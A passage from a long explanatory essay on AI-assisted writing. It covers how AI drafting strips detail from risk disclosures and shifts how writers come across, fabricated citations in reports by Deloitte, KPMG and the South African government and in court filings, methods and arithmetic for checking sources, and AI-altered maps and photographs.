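Even with a perfect detector, the design could not show that AI caused the loss of detail. ChatGPT became available to every company at once, and each chose how much to use it. A company with an uneventful year has little to add to its risk section, so it may let a model write it, and investors will rightly react little to the result. Other things also changed in those years. New rules to streamline risk sections took effect in 2020. Companies then began to add passages about AI itself, many of them generic, as *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found in US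 annual reports. Investors also started to use AI to read what companies disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that the companies most exposed to such readers cut their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT's launch. Risk sections are compulsory, but companies partly decide how much detail to include.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts' reports before and after the data company FactSet introduced an AI platform. It compared the platform's users with other analysts, which should cancel out any change that affected all reports alike. The paper found no systematic change in repetition or readability, though the users' forecasts became less accurate. The loss of accuracy was no greater in reports that came out quickly, although it should have been if analysts were skipping checks to save time. These results don't refute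 Redigolo and Marcarini, because analysts' reports aren't company filings, but they show that AI drafting need not make a text more repetitive.

Some evidence points the other way. *More Than Human* looked for AI-generated language in companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. Calls with more of it were associated with larger stock market reactions, smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and a narrower gap between the prices at which traders buy and sell. A narrower gap usually means that traders are less afraid of dealing with someone better informed. The benefits were greater when the chief executive had an unclear style. The paper concluded that the link is causal, using instrumental variables, a technique that isolates the part of AI use driven by some outside factor. Redigolo and Marcarini found AI text easier to read, but Elizabeth Blankespoor's research on other kinds of filing found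 it harder to read and more positive in tone.

These results may be more compatible than they seem. In an earnings call, the news is mostly in the numbers, and clearer language helps people understand them. In a risk section, the news is in the specific details, so a drafter who sacrifices them for fluency removes the information investors want. This explanation is a guess, but it matches the direction of both market findings. The Esade and Cattolica study is decent evidence that polished risk sections tend to tell investors less, but weak evidence that AI is the cause.

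### How a model changes the impression a writer makes

Röttger and colleagues avoided having to identify AI text by generating it themselves. They gave 1,501 British adults three political propositions each. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models from mid-2025 (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote a paragraph for them based on either their rating, their bullet points or their own paragraph. Participants could edit the model's paragraph as much as they liked, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

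Another 10,017 people, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 qualities. The researchers left out cases where the writer preferred their own version, since those writers would not have sent the AI one. On 100-point scales, AI help made the text seem 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. The writers came across as 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Readers also thought they were richer and better educated.

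When the researchers asked the writers how acceptable each change would be, seeming clearer scored 80.8 out of 100 and seeming more extreme scored 35. The researchers also warned some of a new group of 669 writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme, but the warning did not affect how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it.

The researchers compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate, so "distortion" seems a fair word. However, about half of the people who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better, and clumsy writers can easily misrepresent their own views without AI.

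It also made people seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three. This matters for any document meant to convey how confident the writer is. If a cautious engineer and a certain one both have a model write up their opinions of a bridge, readers may be unable to tell which one has doubts.

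Readers' impressions shifted less when the model had more of the person's own writing. The average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. When it had the whole paragraph, the shift fell to 6.0 if the instruction was to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. An official who jots down a few reasons and lets a model expand them therefore gets little protection against this shift. Writing the full text first gives more protection, but someone still has to check whether the edited version sounds more certain than the author is.

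Telling the model to preserve the writer's position does not replace that check. In a further experiment, the researchers added a 113-word instruction to do so. The AI text still made writers look 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, and the difference could have been due to chance. Generating several versions and using software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own position worked better, cutting the shift to 3.4 points. But writers liked these versions less, preferring them to their own text 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because the selected versions also made them seem less clear and confident. Companies that sell writing tools therefore have little commercial reason to fix the problem.

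The impressions affected what readers did. In one experiment, 802 people received 20p a round and could send some of it to a paragraph's writer, on the understanding that the money would triple and the writer might return a share. They sent 1.56p more to writers with AI help. In another, with 7,996 people, the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.41 points more than the human ones. Both effects were largest where AI had changed the impression most, and Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion is responsible. But AI changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones, so these may simply be the cases in which the person's own paragraph was poor and almost any rewrite would have won more trust.

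The participants were writing about politics with nothing at stake, and newer models may alter impressions differently. A finance chief who could be sued over a sentence will presumably read it more carefully than someone filling in an online survey, but she may also have a long document to approve in a short time.

### What a smoother paragraph leaves out

The valve company's head of supply might write the following paragraph for the annual report. The company, its supplier and the figures are invented.

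> We buy every silicone diaphragm for our ventilator valves from Brandt & Sohn, which makes them at a single plant in Passau. In June the plant flooded and delivered nothing for five weeks. We hold seven weeks' stock, down from twelve last year. A possible replacement supplier in Leeds has sent samples, but we do not expect regulators to approve them before March 2028. If the plant closes again for longer than our stock lasts, we will have to stop making ventilator valves, which brought in 41% of our sales this year.

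A colleague asks a model to make it more concise and give it the tone of an annual report:

> We depend on a few suppliers for some components. Extreme weather or other disruption at a supplier's site could delay deliveries and have a material adverse effect on our results. We manage this risk by keeping appropriate stock levels, and we continue to make good progress in diversifying our supply base.

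The new version is shorter and perfectly grammatical, and an investor who reads it has lost the following:

- The company has one supplier for this part, with one plant. "A limited number" could mean six.
- The flood really happened and stopped deliveries for five weeks. The new text treats disruption as something that might occur one day.
- Stock has fallen from twelve weeks to seven, which "appropriate" conceals.
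- The replacement can't help before March 2028, whereas "good progress" makes it sound close.
- A long closure would halt a product that brings in 41% of sales.

An investor can use the original, but not the smoothed version, to estimate the sales the company would lose in another flood. If the plant closed for ten weeks, the company would have no diaphragms for the last three. Three weeks of valve sales are about 2.4% of total annual sales (3 ÷ 52 × 41%), assuming steady sales and full stock when the plant closes.

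Ordinary fact-checking, which compares each sentence of the new paragraph with the files, would find almost nothing to correct, because the problem is that important facts have been left out. So someone also has to go through the sources and check that the draft still includes those facts. Before anyone uses the model, the head of supply can list the few facts an investor would need. After every revision, including the lawyers', she checks which are still there, and anyone who cut one has to explain why.

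Software can help find the paragraphs that need this attention. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality with a Multidimensional Text Analysis* measures how specific a text is by dividing the number of words in named entities, such as companies, places and dates, by the number of content words. The original paragraph contains about nine different names, dates and quantities, and the smoothed one contains none. The paper also classes a sentence as boilerplate if it contains an eight-word string that occurs in at least 30% of companies' disclosures in a given year. In English, "could have a material adverse effect on our" would be a strong candidate. These scores are useful only for deciding where to look, because a drafter can raise the specificity score by adding names that tell the reader nothing.

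Readers can check a paragraph for boilerplate without software, whether or not AI was used to write it, by putting a competitor's name at the top and seeing if it still works. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) use a similar idea in *The AI Risk Observatory* to grade what UK companies write about the risks of AI. They class a passage as boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any report, as moderate if it identifies a particular area of risk, and as substantive only if it explains how the harm would come about and what concrete measures the company is taking. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained substantive disclosure. A model graded the passages, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between them is large.

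It also helps to compare the paragraph with last year's and ask, as Redigolo suggests, whether the company's risks changed more than the text did. At the valve company, a plant flooded and the spare stock nearly halved, so if the supply paragraph reads much as it did a year ago, it has left something out.

To check the tone, the head of supply can give the paragraph to a colleague who hasn't seen the files and ask how worried the company sounds, from 0 to 100. If the colleague says 30 but she would rate the company's actual worry at 80, the draft is too cheerful, even if every statement in it is defensible.

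The company will still have to remove some details. For instance, its contract with Brandt & Sohn may forbid naming the supplier. A lawyer can then replace the name with "a supplier in Germany" and keep the flood, the seven weeks' stock and the date in March 2028.

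## Checking facts, quotations and sources before release

At the valve company, the head of supply compares the draft with her files to find facts that the model left out. She also has to look for facts, quotations and sources that it invented. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Deloitte, KPMG and the South African government all published documents containing such fabrications, which were discovered only after publication.

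### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise unemployed people who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long. The government paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for it, according to Newsday (2025).

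The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had a chance to catch the errors before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", which appears in a file of the department's emails (DEWR, 2025). Nine were broken links in footnotes. Six of these had a stray space in the web address, but the other three led to "page not found", which can mean the page never existed. The official's timetable allowed one day for the department's comments and one for Deloitte to fix the formatting, with delivery the day after.

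Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts how the errors came to light. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a book to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book and concluded that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked the department and Deloitte about four works. Crawford had confirmed that she had not written either of the two books attributed to her. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, and one by Terry Carney was real but cited under the wrong title.

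About seven hours after the department asked for an explanation, Deloitte replied that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the newspaper found an error in the body of the report. The report quoted a federal judge, "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26 of the welfare-debt case *Amato v Commonwealth*, on who has to prove that such a debt is owed. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders contain neither the quoted words nor a paragraph 25. In three places, the report also gave *Amato* the case number of an unrelated migration case.

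On 2 September Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the finance department. It said that at the end of the project staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. MyAssist, the firm's own AI system, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with its policies but had missed some errors. Six weeks later, however, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, conceded in a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

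Deloitte said it gave the tools its complete source list, but formatting a list of real sources doesn't explain six citations of a nonexistent book with different page numbers. The list may already have been wrong, or the model may have filled in blanks because the instruction was to "complete" the citations. Two web addresses in the footnotes also end in a site's name followed by "+2" or "+10", which often remains when someone copies linked sources out of a ChatGPT answer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody used ChatGPT to find sources as well as to format them.

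The department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. Its deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), wrote to Deloitte that nobody had told her department that AI caused the citation errors. At her request, the firm repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price.

Deloitte's revised report, which the department published on 3 October, disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) reproduces the disclosure, which describes a tool that the department licensed and hosted on its own system. This was the tool approved for analysing code. In its covering letter, Deloitte did not mention adding anything about MyAssist or the separate use of ChatGPT, which Deloitte said had produced the errors. A reader of the new disclosure could easily have blamed the approved tool for the errors.

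The newspaper's reporter, Karp, found new citation errors in the revised version, and two academics whose work it now cited questioned whether that work was relevant. The department posted a further corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). By then, Media Dragon (2025) reported, the partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte, and officials had said they might seek more money back.

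### A Canadian health plan and a KPMG report

In May 2025 the government of Newfoundland and Labrador published a plan for staffing its health service, which Deloitte had written for nearly C$1.6 million. In November The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that the 526-page plan cited papers that do not exist. One of them listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author, but she had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors, according to the article.

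Deloitte Canada said that it stood behind its recommendations and was making "a small number of citation corrections". It also said that "AI was not used to write the report" and that staff had used it selectively to support a few research citations. This may well be true, which would make the plan, like the police report in Birmingham, a document that people wrote with material from a model. But the statement doesn't help a reader who relied on the citations, because an invented paper is useless as evidence whether a person or a model wrote the sentence citing it.

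Deloitte told Brake, in *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, that it was fully responsible for its work, including the accuracy of citations. It is less clear who could hold the firm to that. *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*, published by The Independent, reported that the province's accounting regulator had opened an investigation. The Canadian information-rights group FIPA reported that the regulator later said it would not investigate.

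In June 2026, KPMG, another of the Big Four, withdrew a report whose errors went well beyond its references. The report, from October 2025, described how companies and public bodies around the world were using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, checked all 45 of the report's references. It found that five were accurate, 28 pointed to a real source but got its title, author or date wrong, and 12 were too vague to identify.

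GPTZero also checked whether each of the 33 sources it could identify supported the claim KPMG cited it for. Twelve did, seven supported part of the claim and 14 did not support it. For example, KPMG cited a Microsoft web page about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" on that page are people. KPMG also claimed that a Japanese railway used AI agents to predict disruption, citing a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

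GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and it defines possible hallucinations broadly enough to include a wrong title. But the Financial Times verified the main findings, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, if any, or how much it contributed. GPTZero suspects that KPMG used AI because the mistakes are so regular. The report paraphrased 40 out of 45 titles, whereas a careless person would usually get only some of them wrong.

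In the eight months or so that the report was public, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper repeated its claims, and AI models cited it in their answers. KPMG could withdraw the report but not the claims already repeated elsewhere. EY, a third Big Four firm, had withdrawn a report a month earlier, according to People Matters.

### Can the findings survive false sources?

Deloitte defended both its reports by saying that the errors did not affect the findings. The new version of the Australian report carried a note that the updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*).

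There is a reasonable case for this. The Australian review drew on interviews and internal documents, but much of it compared the department's computer code with the law. If the code applies a penalty that the law doesn't allow, that finding holds even if the report also cites an invented book about welfare law. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a second review of the whole report, which left the findings unchanged. The department's spokesperson also said there were "no changes to the recommendations", according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*.

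To show that the defence is true, a firm would have to establish what the author had relied on for every sentence with a false source. Sometimes the author read a real work and a tool then garbled the reference, in which case correcting the reference completely repairs the sentence. Carney's article may be an example, since he did publish in that issue of that journal. Even so, an academic complained that Carney argues against the kind of system Deloitte cited him to support, which is a common kind of dispute about real sources. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic in nature" and the criticism misguided.

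When a cited source turns out not to exist, sometimes the author already believed the claim and an AI tool supplied the reference afterwards. The claim may still be right, but readers were shown evidence that did not exist. In other cases, the author believed the claim because a tool described a study that supported it. The claim has then lost its support, and the organisation must find new evidence or remove it.

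Deloitte's replacements suggest that it had added several of its references after writing the claims they were meant to support. The report cited Crawford's nonexistent book in six footnotes, for points supposedly made on pages between 45 and 125. Deloitte replaced all six with the same real chapter, which she wrote with two colleagues, but gave no page numbers, which an author who had taken six points from the chapter could have provided. Adams's nonexistent article was about lessons from the social security system. Deloitte replaced it with her real article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, preceded by "Cf", which means "compare" and doesn't claim that the article supports the point. Rudge likewise said the revised references suggested that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source".

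If Deloitte is right that nothing changed, these sources had played no part in reaching the findings. That position is consistent, and probably correct for the findings about code. But it means that some of the footnotes were only for show, in a report for which the client expected, in Rishniw's words, "expert advice underpinned by clear evidence". Most readers could not inspect the code, so they could judge Deloitte's treatment of it only by the care the firm had taken with things they could look up. Rishniw made this point to the firm in private, writing that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis and recommendations.

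The timing also counts against Deloitte, which first gave its assurance on the evening of 22 August, before anyone had reviewed the whole report and before the invented quotation surfaced. Its later review found further errors. In September it sent the department a version with the changes marked, headed "Not for distribution". Publishing that version with a note of the original basis for each affected sentence would have let readers test the defence themselves.

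The defence is weaker in the Canadian case. CTV News reported that one invented paper was supposed to compare the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province and overseas. The plan was meant to guide hiring for ten years, and its cost-effectiveness analyses used false papers. The recommendations could still be sensible, but comparing costs requires real cost data. KPMG could hardly use this defence, because that part of its report consisted of the examples of companies using AI.

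### Government policies and court filings

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government published an 86-page draft policy on AI for public comment, two weeks after the Cabinet approved it, according to Steyn in *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*. AI had invented at least six of the draft's 67 sources. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft later that month. He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly, and he promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance".

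Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", The Next Web reported, although he could have argued that the bibliography does not affect whether the draft's proposals, such as an ombudsperson for AI, are good ideas. Withdrawing a draft is easier than withdrawing a policy already in force, but this withdrawal still left the country without a formal framework for AI and with no date for a new one.

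The news site Rest of World lists the case first in a survey, republished by Scroll, of five times in two years when AI caused problems for governments. The survey describes it as the first time a government had withdrawn a document because of AI fabrications. Newfoundland and Labrador also had a second case. Radio-Canada reported false citations in the province's long-term education plan two months before the errors in Deloitte's health plan became public.

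Courts are stricter and require whoever signs a filing to have checked it. In American federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Trusting a chatbot does not count as a reasonable inquiry, though a court may reduce the penalty for an honest mistake.

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held the lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000 over an appeal for a client serving life for murder. Aarons had used ChatGPT to prepare the brief and filed it without checking it, and it contained fabricated witnesses and false testimony (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal*). The model made up this evidence, unlike in *R v Gibson*, where an officer had a model embellish a real interview. Aarons also faces disciplinary proceedings. South African courts send such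 lawyers to their professional regulator, as Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government notes.

Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that both lawyers and people representing themselves make these errors in court filings, most often after using chatbots. Any count of such cases includes only those that somebody noticed. Courts are better placed than most readers to notice, because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every case in a brief and the judge can do so too. No one had the job of challenging Deloitte's footnotes, but an academic who happened to know Crawford's work noticed errors in them.

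### Why reviewers miss false sources

Deloitte had trained its staff to compare AI output with source materials, and the South African draft went through a department and then the Cabinet, but false references got through in both cases. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero also found false references in papers that had passed peer review for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

One reason is that false sources look right to the people best qualified to judge them. The reference to Carney had the correct author, journal, year and volume. Crawford is a real expert on public law, and Federation Press, the supposed publisher of her book, is a real publisher. A reviewer who knows the field recognises the names and doesn't check further. The report also cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". A department official who later checked it noted that there is a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie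 Cujes, so a person or a program had combined the two names.

Reviewers slow down when a sentence is clumsy or an argument skips a step, because unclear writing is often a sign that the author was confused. A model writes as smoothly about things that didn't happen as about things that did, so reviewers lose this warning sign.

Reviewers also rely on each other. The expert assumes that the editor has looked up the references, the editor assumes that the expert knows them, and the client assumes that it has paid the firm to do both. An organisation can therefore add reviewers without checking any more sources. Suppose three people each open half of a report's 140 references. If they choose independently and at random, 17 or 18 go unopened on average. If they all open the same half because its links work, 70 go unopened, the same number as with one reviewer.

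A tight timetable makes this worse. The Australian official had a day to comment on 237 pages and did well to test any links. It would still have been better to treat the broken link as an unverified source until someone had found the document another way. Broken links usually have innocent causes, so it is easy to list them as formatting problems and leave someone else to fix the address.

Finally, a document can change after the experts have read it. Deloitte's staff used the AI tools on the *Amato* summary and the citations at the end, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". Even formatting needs another review, because it involves rewriting the details that a model is likely to get wrong. Lawyers for Anthropic had the same problem in 2025 when they used Claude to format a citation.

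### Checking every claim against its source

Deloitte's errors came from models that are now old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the number of false references in Deloitte's 2025 report is a poor guide to how often models invent them today. When working from memory, the 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested still invented references in about a third of responses.

Web search should make invented sources rarer, though it does not rule them out. The more persistent danger may be a real source that does not support the claim, as happened with KPMG's references. Several with the wrong title did support what KPMG had written, but of the five that GPTZero counted as accurate, only one fully did. Checking only that the sources existed would have passed the other four.

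What a document needs is a substantive review, in which a competent person tests the claims against evidence and has the power to change or stop the document. For facts, quotations and sources, it could go like this:

1. **Stop editing and make a list.** Once the text is final, enter every source, quotation and number in a table beside the sentence that uses it. If a source appears six times, it gets six rows, because it may support some of the sentences and not others.
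2. **Open every source.** Get it from the publisher, the court or the organisation that issued it, and save a copy. Compare the author, title, date and place of publication one by one. An AI summary or a search result does not count as the source.
3. **Read the passage.** Write down the page and, in a few words, what it shows. If it doesn't support the sentence, change the sentence.
4. **Match every quotation.** Search the original for the exact words, then confirm who said them and whether the surrounding text changes their meaning.
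5. **Trace every number.** Find the table or record it came from, check the unit and the year, and redo any calculation.
6. **Put a name on every row.** One person does the check and enters their name and the date. The signatory sees the finished table, including any rows that are still open, and does not release the document until there are none.

These steps would have caught errors in the Deloitte and KPMG reports very quickly, as four examples show.

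| What the report contained | What the checker does | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Six citations of Crawford's book on the welfare agency | Looks for it in the publisher's catalogue | There is no such book |
| A judge's words at paragraphs 25 and 26 | Searches the court's orders | The orders have no paragraph 25 |
| A web page cited for KPN's use of AI agents | Reads the page | The agents are people |
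| A press release cited for a railway's use of AI agents | Reads it and notes the date | It is from 2019 and does not mention AI |

If nobody can find a cited source, the team should remove the citation and ask what the author relied on. Replacing it with a real paper that says something similar hides the problem, because the author is looking for support for a sentence already written and may choose the first paper that agrees with it. Deloitte's replacement for Adams's article, for example, fit the claim poorly.

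Even a careful checker can make mistakes. After the errors became public, someone at the Australian department went through Deloitte's references line by line. The resulting table has columns for the finding, notes and a link, but none for the claim each source was meant to support. The checker also marked the same 2018 article by Carney as accurate in two documents, although the journal is given as the *Monash University Law Review* in one and the *UNSW Law Journal Forum* in the other. At least one of these is presumably wrong, and the checker probably recognised the title and did not compare the other details.

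Software can do a useful first pass. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms, because it flags anything it cannot verify online. In Deloitte's report, it would presumably have flagged the interview records that the firm held on file. Each false alarm takes a few minutes to check. Relying on the software alone would be riskier, since someone still has to decide whether a passage supports a sentence. Whether a person has reviewed an AI-written text also has consequences under EU law, so it is useful to keep the completed table.

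Checking references is tedious but affordable. At 15 minutes each, 140 references take 35 hours, or roughly one person's working week. Even at A$300 an hour, the check would cost A$10,500, a little over 2% of what the Australian government paid for the report. A team that can't spare the week can cut references that nobody has read.

### Why spot checks fail

Many organisations check a few references and, if those are sound, trust the rest. For example, a reviewer might pick ten references at random from a report with 140, of which 14 are false. These figures are close to those in the Australian case, where Deloitte's reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127 in the revised version, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*. The difference is not an exact count of false entries because Deloitte also replaced some.

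The first reference the reviewer picks is real with probability 126/140. If it is, 125 real ones remain among the other 139, so the second is also real with probability 125/139. This continues down to 117/131 for the tenth. To get the chance that all ten are real, multiply the ten fractions:

126/140 × 125/139 × … × 117/131 ≈ 0.336

So about 34% of the time, the reviewer finds nothing wrong in a report where one reference in ten is false. If the reviewer checks 30 references, the multiplication continues to 97/111 and the chance falls to about 2.8%. But on average the reviewer will still find only three of the 14 false references. If the team corrects those three and publishes, 11 remain.

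Spot checks are much less likely to find any false references when there are fewer of them. This table gives the chance that a random check finds none.

| False references among 140 | Check of 10 | Check of 30 | Check of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 34% | 2.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 69% | 29% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 93% | 79% | 50% |

A single false reference can do damage if it is an invented court judgment in a legal brief or the study behind a cost estimate. A reviewer who checks half the references has only a 50% chance of finding it.

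In practice, spot checks usually catch fewer errors than random checks would, because people check the sources that are easiest to open. In the Australian department's line-by-line check, laws and official statistics mostly passed, while many of the failures were journal articles and obscure reports. A reviewer who clicked on ten links to government websites could easily have found no errors.

A spot check is a good way to reject a draft early. If a reviewer opens ten of a draft's 140 references and finds a false one, the draft should go back to its authors, who then have to check all 140 themselves. If all ten are sound, the reviewer still has to check the other 130.

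## Checking charts, maps and images made with AI

In January 2026 the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie in Idaho. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in a town called Orangeotild and milder gusts just to the south, in Whata Bod. Neither town exists, nor do several others on the map, according to Mellen's Washington Post report *‘Whata Bod’*. The post went up on a Saturday and came down on the Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it.

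An agency spokeswoman said that a local office had used AI to create a base map, the background on which forecasters display their figures. The AI invented city names on the map. She said it had "inadvertently displayed illegible city names", but the names were easy to read. The replacement map also looked AI-generated, though it had fewer errors, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.

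Nothing in the agency's account suggests the forecast itself was wrong, but people on the prairie could hardly use it if they couldn't find their town on the map.

The claims in a map are harder to list and check than those in text because they aren't written as sentences. Each labelled dot implies that a place with that name exists, that it lies at that spot, and that the figure beside it belongs to that place. A map of twelve towns therefore needs 36 checks, and a reviewer who reads only the caption makes none of them. Charts and photographs have the same problem. A bar can be the wrong height for the number printed on it, and editing can remove an object from a photograph without leaving a visible gap.

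### Charts drawn by code and pictures of charts

One way AI can make a chart is for a language model to write a short program that reads figures from a table and calculates the height of each bar. If the axis runs from 0 to 100% over 200 pixels, a value of 41% gets a bar of 82 pixels. Anyone with the table and the program can reproduce the chart. The model may still choose the wrong column, or type in invented figures because it couldn't open the file, but a reviewer can find and correct the faulty line.

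An image model learns from captioned pictures to generate new ones from a description. When asked for a chart, it produces a picture that looks like one, but it has no data to plot unless someone supplies the figures. Even then, it draws both the bars and the digits as shapes, and no formula ties a bar's height to its label. The same request usually produces a different picture the next time, so nobody can rerun the chart to find the source of an error. Asking the model to fix one label may also change parts that were right.

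For charts and maps that people rely on, an organisation should use plotting or mapping software, which a language model can help operate. A reviewer can compare an AI-generated picture of a chart or map with the real data, but anyone who has the data could use it to draw a proper one instead.

Charts can go wrong in the same way without an image model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream with bar charts comparing it to earlier models. FlowingData (2025), a site about data graphics, pointed out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the one for 30.8% and shorter than the one for 52.8%. On a second chart, about deception by the models, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the one for 47.4.

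Starting an axis above zero, which companies often do to exaggerate small differences, can't explain these bars, because a larger value still gets a taller bar on an ordinary axis. Viewers could tell that the charts were wrong without seeing the underlying data, but not whether the error was in the bars or the numbers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the numbers on one slide were accurate and the bars wrong, while "on another slide we screwed up numbers", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post.

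Nobody has established that ChatGPT drew the charts, though it was reasonable to suspect it. Altman blamed human error by people who "were working late and were very tired". Tech.co noted that the public has only Altman's word for this, and that an AI company would be reluctant to blame its own product. His explanation is still plausible, since a tired employee can easily distort a chart by resizing bars by hand in presentation software. Comparing the bars with their labels for a minute would have exposed the problem, however they were drawn.

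### When an edit changes the evidence

In 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted on Facebook a photograph of drugs and equipment it had seized from a house. An officer had asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to the picture. Hundreds of commenters noticed malformed text and muddled lines, and some said AI must have generated the image.

The department denied using AI to alter the photograph. It wrote that the packaging was probably foreign and that "it is possible that whoever made the packaging used AI", according to Womack in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*. Hours later the department apparently deleted both posts, published the original photograph and admitted that the app had changed the packaging and other details. The text on the real packages was in English, and the edited version had obscured some items and removed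 others.

An image model can respond to a request to add a badge to a photograph by generating the whole picture again, using the original as a guide. When it does, it redraws the small print on a package as something that resembles small print. The officer had expected ChatGPT to work like an ordinary photo editor, which places the badge over one corner and leaves the rest alone. The department said in its apology, quoted by KEYT, that it had not known adding a logo this way could change so much of a picture.

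The police had a reason for their first answer, because drug packaging often does carry gibberish. But they were wrong to judge the picture by what such packages usually look like instead of comparing it with the original, which the officer still had. When he showed the original to a captain, Steven Goldberg, they both saw the differences. If the officer had sent both versions to the colleague who posted the edited picture, that colleague could have noticed them too.

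Westbrook's police no longer use AI for social media posts. The picture was used for publicity, not as a court exhibit, but a defence lawyer would have good reason to ask which other photographs the police had put through the app.

Using AI to sharpen a blurred photograph carries a similar risk. In September 2025 the FBI published two photographs of a person it wanted to identify after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah. Members of the public used AI tools to sharpen them, and the Washington County Sheriff's Office posted one of the results as a "much clearer image of the suspect", according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. DW compared that image with the FBI's photograph and found an added watch, a garbled symbol on the man's cap and a distorted flag on his shirt.

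If a camera records a face as a few dozen blurred pixels, the missing detail can't be recovered. An AI tool that sharpens the image fills in likely features, which may belong to nobody or to someone else. This could do harm in a manhunt, because a witness who saw the wanted man might decide that he didn't match the sharpened image.

In January 2026, the White House deliberately altered a photograph of an arrest. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, being arrested over a protest at a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. The White House then posted a version with tears running down her face and a caption calling her "a far-left agitator", as CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reported. The second post came half an hour after the first and did not mention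 the change, according to Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, told The Intercept (2026) that she "definitely wasn't crying".

A White House spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, defended the picture as a meme and wrote, "The memes will continue." People usually recognise a meme as a joke, but this image was highly realistic and had no watermark, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. Better checking would not have prevented it, because the White House knew the picture was false and stood by it. The public could see that the tears had been added because Noem had already posted the original.

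### Why readers seldom check a picture

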